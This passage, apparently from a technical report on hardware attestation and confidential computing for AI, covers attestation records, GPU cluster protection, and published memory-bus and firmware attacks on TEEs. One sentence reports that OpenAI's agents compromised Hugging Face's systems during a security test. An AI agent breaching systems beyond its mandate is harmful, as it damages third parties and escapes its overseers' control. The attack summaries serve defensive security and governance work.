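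*TRACE* uses the IETF's format for attestation claims and puts several kinds of evidence into one signed record. Its sample record describes an agent that processes payments:

- **Model:** the provider, name and version, and a hash of the weights
- **Environment:** the type of TEE, here AMD's, and its measurement
- **Policy:** a hash of the rules for the agent, and whether the system enforced them
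- **Data:** a label, in this case "confidential"
- **Tools:** the number of calls the agent made, here three, and a hash of the full list
- **Checks:** how the software was built, the verifier's verdict and a link to a public log

An investigator could use this record to confirm that nobody had edited the list of tool calls afterwards, but would need to obtain the list separately, since the record contains only its hash. The investigator could likewise use the policy's hash to confirm which rules applied, but not whether they had a loophole. A call that bypassed the measured software would not appear in the list.

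The entry for the weights may be weak evidence of which model is running. The sample names a Claude model, which companies normally access through Anthropic over the internet. In that case, the agent's TEE never receives the weights and cannot hash them, so the hash would have to come from Anthropic. Unless Anthropic's own server attested to the hash, the entry would be only a signed copy of Anthropic's claim. The sample also has no separate entries for adapters, system prompts or sampling settings.

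Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes OPAQUE as a confidential computing vendor. OPAQUE promoted TRACE by citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls remained in force. The point is fair, but OPAQUE has a commercial interest in making it, because companies that need TRACE records also need confidential computing. AMD and Intel sell the processors for it. The specification's list of supported platforms includes one called "opaque".

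With the Linux Foundation in control, OPAQUE should find it harder to shape the standard around its own products. The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the count doesn't show how many companies use it. When OPAQUE introduced TRACE in June, it was a developer preview whose format could still change.

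## What changes when a workload spans thousands of accelerators?

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of accelerators that work together for weeks. Checking each server separately does not protect such a job. NVIDIA can now protect up to 72 GPUs as one unit, but none of the standards described so far explains how to combine hundreds of these units.

### Why checking each server is not enough

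During training, each accelerator typically handles part of the data or part of the model. The accelerators then exchange results, often at every step, to keep their weight updates consistent. Anyone who can read this traffic may learn the weights or the training data. A server with one GPU has only the path between processor and GPU to protect, while a cluster also has paths between GPUs, servers and racks.

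Switches carry much of the traffic between GPUs. If the GPUs do not encrypt it, the switches can read it, and the customer has to trust the switch firmware as much as the GPU firmware. Some switches also add up results from several GPUs in transit, which ordinary encryption prevents. Network cards connect the servers and may have direct access to GPU memory, so the customer needs measurements from them too.

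The set of machines also changes during the job. NVIDIA's newest racks can reroute traffic around a faulty part without stopping the work. According to NVIDIA's driver notes, the links between GPUs keep running at reduced speed if a switch tray fails or is removed. This improves reliability, but a machine's parts may change after the customer has approved it. A compromised replacement could leak any weights and keys that the rest of the group shares with it.

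### What Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin support

NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a connection that carries up to 1,800 gigabytes a second per Blackwell GPU, counting both directions. In Yin and Wang's tests, encrypted transfers through a bounce buffer reached only 11 gigabytes a second, so NVLink needs dedicated encryption hardware.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, does not encrypt NVLink traffic. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this mode gives all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine. Data between the processor and the GPUs passes through encrypted bounce buffers. The same virtual machine also gets the server's four switches, and NVIDIA's attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. No other customer shares the switches, but somebody who tapped the NVLink wiring could read the data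 passing between GPUs.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, for up to eight GPUs. The white paper described this in August 2025, before customers could use it. NVIDIA's release notes that month (NVIDIA, 2025) listed only single-GPU protection for the B200. A user later confirmed in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver. By mid-2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* listed eight-GPU support for both the B200 and the B300.

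NVIDIA also tested a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on a B300 server. Confidential mode reduced output per GPU by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the number and length of requests. The headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance is therefore close to the best case. The test covered only inference, and training often depends more on traffic between GPUs.

NVIDIA says Rubin extends protection to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, contains 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors. According to NVIDIA, it encrypts traffic between GPUs, between processors, and between the two, and uses TDISP and IDE for other devices. The company also says customers can check the processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values that NVIDIA supplies. Gu and colleagues' independent study did not cover this rack.

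It is unclear whether the earlier Blackwell racks offer the same protection. They use NVIDIA's Grace processor, and NVIDIA's comparison table lists confidential computing on Grace as "NA". But Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing for the GB300 NVL72, a Grace-based rack. A customer should ask for attestation evidence from such a rack before relying on the protection.

| Generation | Largest protected unit | Traffic between GPUs |
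|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Blackwell racks with Grace processors | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

GPU confidential computing can protect workloads that span several GPUs in a single server. NVIDIA's release notes listed an eight-GPU mode for Hopper by August 2025, and Intel's documentation from June 2026 lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and B200, with at most eight GPUs in each request. Some papers on AI governance still describe multi-GPU protection as unavailable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing an earlier paper, stated in April that GPU confidential computing did not yet support multi-GPU workloads, which was already out of date for a single server.

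However, Ansari was right about the larger scale. Frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and the vendor documents do not describe a protected unit of that size. NVIDIA is helping to plan a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 of its 72-GPU racks.

Attesting several GPUs does not protect the traffic between them. Eight H100s could all pass attestation and still exchange data unencrypted. Intel's attestation result contains a verdict for each GPU and one overall verdict, but its sample result has no entries for the switches or links.

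### From one rack to the next

Traffic between racks leaves the protected unit and travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand, through switches that other customers may share. The software in each rack therefore has to encrypt the data before sending it, using keys that only attested machines receive. If a network card does the encryption instead, the card has access to the unencrypted data, so it also has to be trustworthy.

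The older standards can help identify these parts. The glossary of NVIDIA's guide to attesting network equipment includes SPDM, DICE, the TPM and CoRIM. But a genuine card with approved firmware may still be connected to the wrong network, and its measurements would not reveal this.

### One false alarm in 10,000

Attestation can fail even when nobody has tampered with anything. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that one version of Hopper's firmware could make a GPU lose its connection during start-up in Protected PCIe mode. To a verifier, this GPU would look much like one that somebody had removed. Intel notes that the nonce may expire before the check finishes if NVIDIA's verification service is slow, and recommends that customers' software try again.

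Such errors matter much more in a large cluster. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a healthy device once in every 10,000 checks, and the errors are independent. A healthy device then passes with a probability of 0.9999. For 10,000 healthy devices:

chance that all pass = 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

chance of at least one false rejection ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, or 63%

The verifier would need an error rate of about one in a million to have a 99 percent chance of no false rejections in one round. Checking every minute increases the number of false rejections, as the table shows for the original error rate.

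| Healthy devices | Chance of a false rejection in one round | Average false rejections per day, with a check every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 1.2 |
| 72 | 0.7% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1,440 |
| 27,500 | 94% | 3,960 |

Most rejections may then be false. If one device in 100,000 is compromised, a cluster of 10,000 contains 0.1 compromised devices on average. Each round also produces about one false rejection, so only about one rejection in eleven is genuine, even if the verifier catches every compromised device.

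According to the Trusted Computing Group, a verifier's decision can determine whether an operator scraps a machine, so one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be scrapped by mistake. Large AI supercomputers also have almost no spare capacity, so widespread failures can leave the whole system idle. The group wants nearly all failures to reflect genuine problems, because operators could not otherwise justify scrapping the machines that fail.

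False alarms can also weaken security, since an operator who loses a day's work to each one has a strong reason to relax the policy. A better response is to check again before rejecting a device. If errors are independent, requiring two failures in a row cuts the chance of at least one false rejection among 10,000 devices from 63 percent to 0.01 percent. Rechecking does not help with a firmware bug or an incorrect reference value, which will produce the same failure every time. A sensible policy would withhold new secrets from a suspect device immediately but scrap it only after somebody has examined it.

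### Attestation that continues after start-up

NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event". By the end of a 30-day training run, the evidence could therefore be 30 days old, and an attacker might have taken over the software soon after startup.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary have drafted a method for checking systems repeatedly. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) extends the IETF's RATS architecture and divides the evidence into three layers: hardware and firmware, the software the operator installed, and the behaviour of the running system. The last layer includes changes to the operating system's kernel, new programs and unexpected network connections.

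A check then runs as follows.

1. A program inside the protected machine collects the evidence, by default every 60 seconds.
2. An appraiser inside or next to the same protected area compares it with the reference values. The raw evidence, which may amount to gigabytes, therefore does not have to leave the machine.
3. A publisher signs and sends out the verdict, which is pass, alert or fail. Each message has a higher number than the last, so nobody can replay an old one.
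4. The relying party acts on the verdict, for example by cutting off access to decryption keys.

A machine that sends nothing for twice the normal interval (two minutes by default) counts as failed and loses its trusted status. A restarted machine begins a new session and has to pass every check again.

These rules make it hard for an attacker to hide a problem by blocking messages, but they can severely disrupt a training job. If one GPU fails, the whole machine fails and loses trust immediately. At the error rate in the table, an eight-GPU server would needlessly lose access to its keys about once a day. A two-minute network fault could disqualify every machine at once. Operators can lengthen the interval between checks, but this gives an attacker more time before the next one.

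The checks also miss intruders who stay within the expected pattern of behaviour, as Spina and colleagues acknowledge. The draft gives one verdict per machine, so somebody still has to decide what 1,250 verdicts mean for a job with 10,000 GPUs.

The draft also covers a problem with load balancers, which inference services often use to distribute requests among many servers. If the load balancer decrypts the customer's connection, the customer can no longer confirm that the connection ends inside an attested machine. Spina and colleagues recommend load balancers that forward connections without decrypting them. The alternative is a second layer of encryption between the customer's software and the attested machine.

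### Checkpoints and replaced servers

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume after a failure. A checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model, and the cluster usually has to keep it on ordinary storage.

Authenticated encryption hides a checkpoint's data and reveals any changes to it. Spina and colleagues propose using it to check stored weights too, which avoids the delay of hashing them at start-up. But an old checkpoint also decrypts correctly, so an operator could restore last week's and silently undo a week of training, such as safety training, unless the job keeps a protected record of which checkpoint is the latest.

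A confidential training job could replace a failed server in this way:

1. The coordinating program pauses the job and removes the failed server from the list of members.
2. The new server attests, including its GPUs, switches and network cards.
3. The members agree on new keys for their traffic, so that the removed server cannot read it if somebody repairs and reconnects it.
4. The new server receives the keys, loads the latest checkpoint and rejoins the job.

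The coordinator also needs to preserve the evidence, because by the end of the run some of the original hardware may be gone. It could sign a record with each checkpoint:

record = Sign(coordinator's key, H(previous record) || H(checkpoint) || H(list of members) || time)

At one record an hour, a 30-day run would produce 720 records. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so an auditor would notice if somebody removed a record from the middle. The auditor would also need the attestation results for the members, including the coordinator.

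Suppose a server passes a check at noon and fails the next one at one o'clock. Nobody knows when the problem began, so everything the server contributed after noon is suspect. The developer can return to the noon checkpoint and repeat an hour's work. With daily checks, it could be a full day's work. Repeating the work restores the model's integrity, but it cannot recover weights the server has already leaked.

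### What a cluster standard would have to define

A cluster standard would first need to define **group identity**, meaning which devices belong to the job at a given moment. A simple version could be a hash of the members' public keys and a number that increases with every change:

group identity = H(change number || list of members' public keys)

Each member would include this hash in its own evidence, so a verifier would notice if an operator showed different lists to different members. A cluster standard could not assume, as the draft by Kostal and colleagues does, that nobody adds a GPU later.

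It would also have to describe the **topology**, or how the devices are connected. Each GPU and switch could sign the identity of the device at the other end of each of its links, and the verifier could check that both ends agree. Otherwise, an operator could connect genuine GPUs through an unapproved switch.

To handle partial failure, a standard would need to treat a wrong measurement, a missing reply and an unavailable verification service as separate cases. For each, it should specify whether the job may continue, whether the device keeps its keys and how long the device has to recover. It should also specify whether a rack that has lost a switch tray still counts as the rack the customer approved.

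Finally, a customer cannot easily examine thousands of reports every minute, so the standard would need a format for **aggregated evidence**. The operator could combine the reports from 382 racks in a tree of hashes, and nine neighbouring hashes would prove that one rack's report was included. But the tree would not show that every rack had passed, so an attested program would have to check the reports and list every device it rejected or excluded. If 9,998 of 10,000 devices pass, the customer still needs to know whether the other two have the keys.

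## How can these guarantees be broken, and what has been done about it?

Researchers have broken the protections of confidential servers both with software alone and with cheap devices attached to the memory. Vendors usually patch the software flaws, but they cannot patch the memory weakness in processors already on sale, and they say they never promised to stop physical attacks.

### Four kinds of attacker

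Attackers differ mainly in what they can reach:

- **Remote software.** The attacker gets malware onto the machine, for example through a malicious app.
- **Malicious operator.** The attacker controls the server's hypervisor and firmware but leaves the hardware alone.
- **Physical possession.** The attacker can open the server and attach equipment.
- **Compromised manufacturer.** The attacker can build a weakness into a chip, sign harmful firmware or copy keys at the factory.

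The table shows what each design claims to resist.

| Standard or product | Remote software | Malicious operator | Physical possession | Compromised manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM, DICE | Reveals altered firmware | Reveals altered firmware, but does not hide running programs | Depends on the product | No |
| GlobalPlatform TEE | Yes | Yes, if malware controls the phone's ordinary operating system | Normally not if the attacker opens the chip's package | No |
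| SPDM | Reveals altered firmware | Protects messages in a session | Protects messages on the wiring | No |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes, apart from many side channels | No | No |
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Yes for the PCI Express wiring, no for an opened GPU package | No |
| O-TTPS | Not its subject | Not its subject | Tampering before delivery | Partly, through rules for staff and suppliers |

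The processor and the GPU in a confidential AI server are designed to withstand different physical attacks. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's design is meant to protect data even if someone taps the wiring between the two. The only attackers it doesn't aim to stop are those who open the GPU's package and probe the unencrypted memory inside. Intel and AMD don't claim to stop anyone who taps the processor's memory, which sits in removable modules and is much easier to reach. An operator can therefore attack the processor instead of the GPU.

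A compromised manufacturer is worse still, because every form of attestation starts from a key that the manufacturer certified. Buying the processor and GPU from different companies does not solve this, since the weights pass through both.

### Cheap devices on the memory wiring

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. In autumn 2025, researchers announced three attacks that use an interposer: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

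All three exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. Intel's earlier SGX for PCs encrypted up to 512 megabytes and could detect when somebody had put old data back. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the server version gave up that protection to encrypt as much as a terabyte. The server version also uses deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. For example, if the number 7 at one address encrypts to c41e, an observer who sees c41e there again knows that the 7 has returned.

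Some interposers only observe memory traffic, and attackers use such repetitions to work out secrets. Others interfere with the memory, which works because the processor can't tell current data from old data. The table includes a fourth attack, DDRop, from September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Memory | Equipment cost | Affected products | Main result |
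|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Listens | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Exposes attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory addresses | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads and changes SGX memory; corrupts or replays SEV-SNP memory |
| TEE.fail | Listens | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Exposes Intel attestation keys and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |
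| DDRop | Discards new data | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads and changes TDX memory; forges TDX attestation |

The figure for WireTap is the upper end of a range in Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The low prices matter because operators of TEE services had often dismissed such attacks as needing expensive laboratory equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a cloud operator already has.

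Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which a memory module misreported its size. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first and redirects addresses only later, so start-up checks don't detect it. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the problem.

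DDR5 blocked that address trick, but in *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a different attack, which uses an interposer to make the memory ignore a write without the processor detecting it. They used it to read a protected TDX virtual machine, then restored its original data so that the machine showed no sign of the attack. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one.

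Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode would stop the first of these attacks but not the second, so it would do little to protect a model's owner. If an operator can start a fake virtual machine with the right measurement, the key server will send that machine the key to the model's weights, and the operator won't need to break into the real one.

### How one stolen key casts doubt on every machine

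Each Intel server has an Intel-certified key that authenticates the keys used to sign its attestation quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They could then sign quotes containing any measurements they liked, on computers with no protection.

Suppose an operator rents out 10,000 servers and extracts the key from one of them. When a customer requests evidence from any of the other 9,999, the operator can reply with a forged quote signed with the stolen key. The forged quote's certificates lead back to Intel, its nonce is fresh and its measurements match the reference values, so the customer can no longer tell whether a quote describes the server it is supposed to, even though nobody has tampered with the other servers. If the customer's policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, evidence from honest operators becomes doubtful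 too, because the dishonest operator can forge evidence that passes the same checks.

A customer who records the certificate used for each quote would have a better chance of detecting a stolen key, because one processor would appear to run in thousands of places. A customer who accepts quotes only from processors on an approved list would be safer still, unless the stolen key came from one of them.

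The theft also undermined GPU attestation, although Chuang and colleagues did not steal an NVIDIA key. They attacked dstack, Phala's software for running applications inside TDX, and presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. Software inside the virtual machine can normally check that the report comes from the attached GPU. But the verifier's only evidence that this software is present is the TDX quote, which the researchers had forged. As a result, a front end for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

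### The vendors' reply

Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM in the public list of software and hardware vulnerabilities, pointing out that it had described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

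The reply is a fair reading of the documentation. It is also reasonable when a hospital rents a server from a large cloud provider. The provider has locked buildings and a reputation to protect, so the likely physical attacker is a dishonest technician, whom guards and access logs may deter.

Declaring physical attacks out of scope fails when the operator is the party being checked, because it excludes the most likely attacker. For example, an AI developer that runs its own data centre might promise a business partner to run only an approved model. The guards work for the developer, and its staff can open any server and take as long as they need. The $159 interposer costs little compared with the servers.

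Whether a vendor treats an attack as out of scope is also partly a business decision. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model. AMD still released mitigations in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence, which was possible because firmware could fix the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out a firmware fix for its memory encryption.

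For current processors, the practical alternative is to check where the hardware is. Intel says that platform owners can identify the processors they control during attestation, and some TEE services now accept only machines in known data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. This helps a customer who trusts the organisation, but not one who suspects it, because the organisation is vouching for itself. The business partner in the example would need to have an independent company host the servers, or to seal and inspect them itself.

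### Attacks through software

Intel and AMD do claim to resist an operator who attacks only through software, so these attacks break a promise that the vendors made.

**Mior**, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, targets the startup of AMD servers. During startup, a security processor fills in a table of who owns each part of the memory. The researchers interfered so that part of the table stayed blank while the server appeared to start normally. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they made a malicious virtual machine attest as a harmless one.

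An attacker must control the server's start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card, and an operator controls both. The researchers tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but believe two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

**Skyfall**, which became public in the same week, exploits traces of data that AMD processors leave in their internal memory. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk encryption key. They had modified the test machine to pause at the right moment, which made the demonstration easier than a real attack, but they named an existing technique that could replace the modification.

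Skyfall is a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from how a machine behaves instead of reading them directly. TDXRay, another side-channel attack, traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. A language model's tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so its pattern of memory use could reveal something about a prompt. AMD's document *TDXRay* describes such techniques as known and out of scope. It advises developers to write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets, which is realistic for a short encryption routine but hard for a large inference program.

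TPMs have had side-channel problems as well. In the TPM-FAIL attacks of 2019, researchers recovered private keys from Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs by measuring tiny differences in signing time, even though the STMicroelectronics chip had a security certificate. An earlier flaw, ROCA, was simpler and worse because an attacker needed only the public key to calculate the private key. Infineon's chips chose the prime numbers for RSA keys too predictably.

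In December 2025 PCI-SIG disclosed three flaws in the specification for IDE, the encryption for PCI Express, that could make a device accept outdated or misdirected data. As with the SPDM authentication flaw, a product could follow the standard correctly and still be vulnerable. PCI-SIG rated the flaws as low severity because an attacker needs physical or other low-level access to the connection, but IDE is meant to resist attackers with such access.

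A customer can also check one machine and unknowingly send its data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection, and none prevented such a diversion. Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp was among those affected. The diversion is possible because the evidence identifies the software but not the machine running it. A key server is therefore safer if it checks that the public key is in the evidence and also releases keys only to particular machines.

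GPU memory can be vulnerable to Rowhammer attacks, in which a program reads certain memory locations so often that bits in neighbouring ones change. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that one such attack on a consumer GPU gave researchers full control of the host computer. This does not show that NVIDIA's confidential mode fails, because a cloud operator already controls the host.

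### Patching, raising the minimum version and revoking keys

Recovery from a firmware flaw normally takes several steps.

1. The vendor releases corrected firmware with a higher security version.
2. The operator installs it, and the chip's attestation key changes.
3. Verifiers raise the lowest version they accept.
4. The vendor revokes the certificates of any keys that it knows somebody has stolen.

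If verifiers raise the minimum before operators can update, they reject healthy servers, but waiting lets an attacker keep using the flaw. For Mior and Skyfall, AMD listed its first fixes in August 2026, but planned to give server makers the complete firmware only in November and December. Customers then had to wait for the server makers.

Patching the firmware also may not be enough. After ROCA, for instance, updating a TPM did not strengthen the weak keys it had already generated, so users had to replace them.

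AMD's SEV-SNP shows how the second step works. Each chip has a root secret, and the start-up code hashes it repeatedly to produce a different secret for each firmware version. Leaving out some details, the rule is

secret for version v = H(secret for version v + 1)

The highest version is 255, and its secret is the root secret. Version 7 therefore receives the root secret after 248 rounds of hashing, and version 6 receives it after 249. Firmware with version 7 can calculate the secret for version 6 by hashing once more, but firmware with version 6 cannot calculate the secret for version 7, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. If an attacker steals the secret for version 6, the operator can install version 7, and verifiers can refuse anything older.

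The whole scheme depends on the root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processor with SEV-SNP, using only software. AMD had stopped firmware from reading the secret's storage but not from writing to it, and write access was enough to reveal the secret. An attacker who has the secret can calculate the keys for every version, including those AMD has not yet released, so raising the minimum version is useless.

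AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an older flaw the company had already disclosed. But that flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture, and an operator can reinstall the old firmware to exploit it. A model's owner would do better to refuse Milan processors altogether.

Keys fixed in silicon are the hardest case. NVIDIA permanently sets each Blackwell GPU's signing key during manufacture. If somebody extracts the key from one GPU, NVIDIA can revoke its certificate, and the operator must then replace the GPU to pass attestation again. If a design flaw exposes the keys of a whole generation, revoking them all would make every honest owner's GPUs of that generation fail attestation.

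Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft. Researchers announce their attacks, but a criminal or an intelligence service would keep quiet, and a verifier cannot tell from a forged quote that the key was stolen.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

So far the attackers have stolen keys or exploited mistakes. A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones, for both RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that most attestation now uses. Its owner could then forge evidence from any machine. Hash functions are much less vulnerable, so the hash calculations behind TPM registers and DICE secrets should remain secure.

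Encrypted connections need attention first, because an operator could record encrypted weights today and decrypt them years later. Signatures are less urgent because they become a risk only once attackers can forge them, but today's chips may still be in use by then, and replacing their keys is slow.

SPDM 1.4 adds three algorithms that the US government has standardised. ML-KEM protects the session keys. The controller sends a temporary public key, and the GPU uses it to create a shared secret and an encrypted copy that only the controller can open. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, produce signatures. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, whereas SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Since SPDM cannot combine an old signature with a new one, a designer who distrusts lattices could choose SLH-DSA and accept its longer signatures.

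DMTF gives each signing algorithm its own bank of up to eight certificate slots, so a GPU can hold an elliptic-curve identity for old controllers and an ML-DSA identity for new ones. This eases the transition, but a controller that still accepts the old identity remains open to forgery.

Version 185 of the TPM 2.0 library adds the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The size of ML-DSA signatures is a burden for small chips. An elliptic-curve signature of the kind common in servers takes 96 bytes, while one from the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627. Products can comply with GlobalPlatform's latest interface without supporting its post-quantum algorithms. Intel also plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

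New specifications do not change the chips already in servers. A firmware update might add ML-DSA to some of them, but the start-up code in permanent memory will still check firmware with the old algorithm. Anyone who can forge the old signatures could install their own firmware. Buyers of new GPUs should therefore ask whether the permanent start-up code can check a post-quantum signature.

The chip also needs a certificate for its new key. A DICE device can derive that key from its existing secret, but it has to prove to the manufacturer that the key is its own. It would normally do this remotely by signing with its old key, so the manufacturer has to issue new certificates while the old signatures are still trustworthy. After that, the manufacturer could not tell the real chip from an impostor without physically examining it.

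## Who tests products against the standards, and are AI accelerators covered?

Independent laboratories try to break TPMs and phone TEEs before certifying them. No data-centre GPU or TPU appears to have passed a comparable evaluation as a TEE. NVIDIA's H100 has passed a US and Canadian government test of its cryptography, but that test does not cover its isolation.

### Conformance and security evaluation

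A conformance test checks that a product's interface behaves as the specification requires. In a security evaluation, a laboratory studies the product and tries to break it. A TEE might pass every conformance test and still be insecure, for example if an oversized input that the tests didn't include lets malware read another application's keys.

GlobalPlatform runs functional and security testing programs, and approved laboratories do the testing. Global Security Mag describes the functional test suite as the basis for a minimum level of interoperability, and the security test suite as a way to measure a TEE against a set of security requirements.

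DMTF has no conformance programme for SPDM. In April 2026 its website listed one for only a single standard, DASH, which covers remote management of desktop and laptop computers. DMTF publishes a free tool that sends SPDM requests to a device and checks the replies, but manufacturers run it themselves. "Supports SPDM" on a GPU's data sheet is therefore the manufacturer's own claim. A conformance programme would not have caught the authentication flaw in SPDM 1.1 to 1.2.1, because the flaw was in the standard itself.

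### How a TPM gets its certificate

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) requires both kinds of test. For conformance, the manufacturer runs TCG's automated tests on its own chip and submits the results. TCG confirms that the results show a pass but does not check them against the product, according to its *PC Client TPM Certification* (2015).

For security, the manufacturer needs a certificate under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body, often a national agency, reviews the evaluation. The requirements come from a protection profile, which sets out what a class of products must protect and against whom. TCG wrote the profile for PC TPMs.

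TCG requires a level it calls "EAL4+ Moderate". The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how closely the laboratory examines the design and how the company develops it, so a higher EAL doesn't necessarily mean a stronger chip. "Moderate" describes the attacker that the chip has to resist.

One Nuvoton TPM, for example, has a French certificate that runs from April 2024 to April 2029, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. Researchers could find new attacks in that time. In 2019, they broke a certified STMicroelectronics TPM by measuring its signing times. Buyers should also check a chip's status, because TCG may list a product as "In Progress" before its security certificate is final.

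TCG has also set requirements for TPMs that vendors advertise as safe against quantum computers. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports that buyers can now ask for evidence that a TPM meets a written baseline.

### The TEE Protection Profile

GlobalPlatform's TEE Protection Profile does the same job for TEEs. The assets it protects include the code, data and keys of trusted applications, and the TEE's own firmware, stored data and random number source.

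The assumed attack has two phases. In the identification phase, a skilled attacker finds a weakness, perhaps with laboratory equipment. In the exploitation phase, somebody exploits that weakness on other devices, remotely or with a tool downloaded from the internet. This model suits phones, where the main concern is an attack that spreads to millions of devices.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI certified the profile at EAL2, with an additional attack test designed for TEEs. According to GlobalPlatform, the worldwide agreement on Common Criteria recognises this only as EAL2, while a smaller European agreement also recognises the additional test. Outside Europe, a buyer's government may therefore recognise the basic attack tests in EAL2 but not the additional one.

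The laboratory scores each attack by the effort it takes, based on the attacker's time, expertise, tools and knowledge of the design, and on the number of devices needed. In conference slides, GlobalPlatform set the threshold at 21 points for the two phases together, and a certified TEE must resist every attack that scores less. The points in this example are invented.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Using it on another phone |
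|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 | 0 |
| Number of devices | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **5** |

The attack scores 20 and succeeds, so the TEE fails. If the manufacturer adds a defence that makes the attack take longer to develop, raising the points for time from 4 to 6, the score becomes 22 and the TEE passes. The attack still works, but it now takes more effort than the certificate covers.

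Scores can also fall after certification. GlobalPlatform notes that AI is becoming a powerful tool for finding vulnerabilities and generating attacks. If AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find this attack by three points each, the score would drop from 22 to 16, and the same TEE would fail.

A threshold chosen for phones also means little for a rented server. A phone thief has to buy tools and hire experts, but a cloud operator may already have both, and thousands of identical devices to practise on. The operator may not need an attack that spreads, because stealing a model's weights once is enough.

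By 2021, Alibaba, Huawei, Samsung, Trustonic and Watchdata had certified TEE products, according to *GlobalPlatform Evolves TEE Security Certification to Simplify Creation of Secure Devices* (Jacob, 2021). That year, GlobalPlatform began letting makers of chips, operating systems and devices certify their parts separately.

### SESIP and PSA Certified

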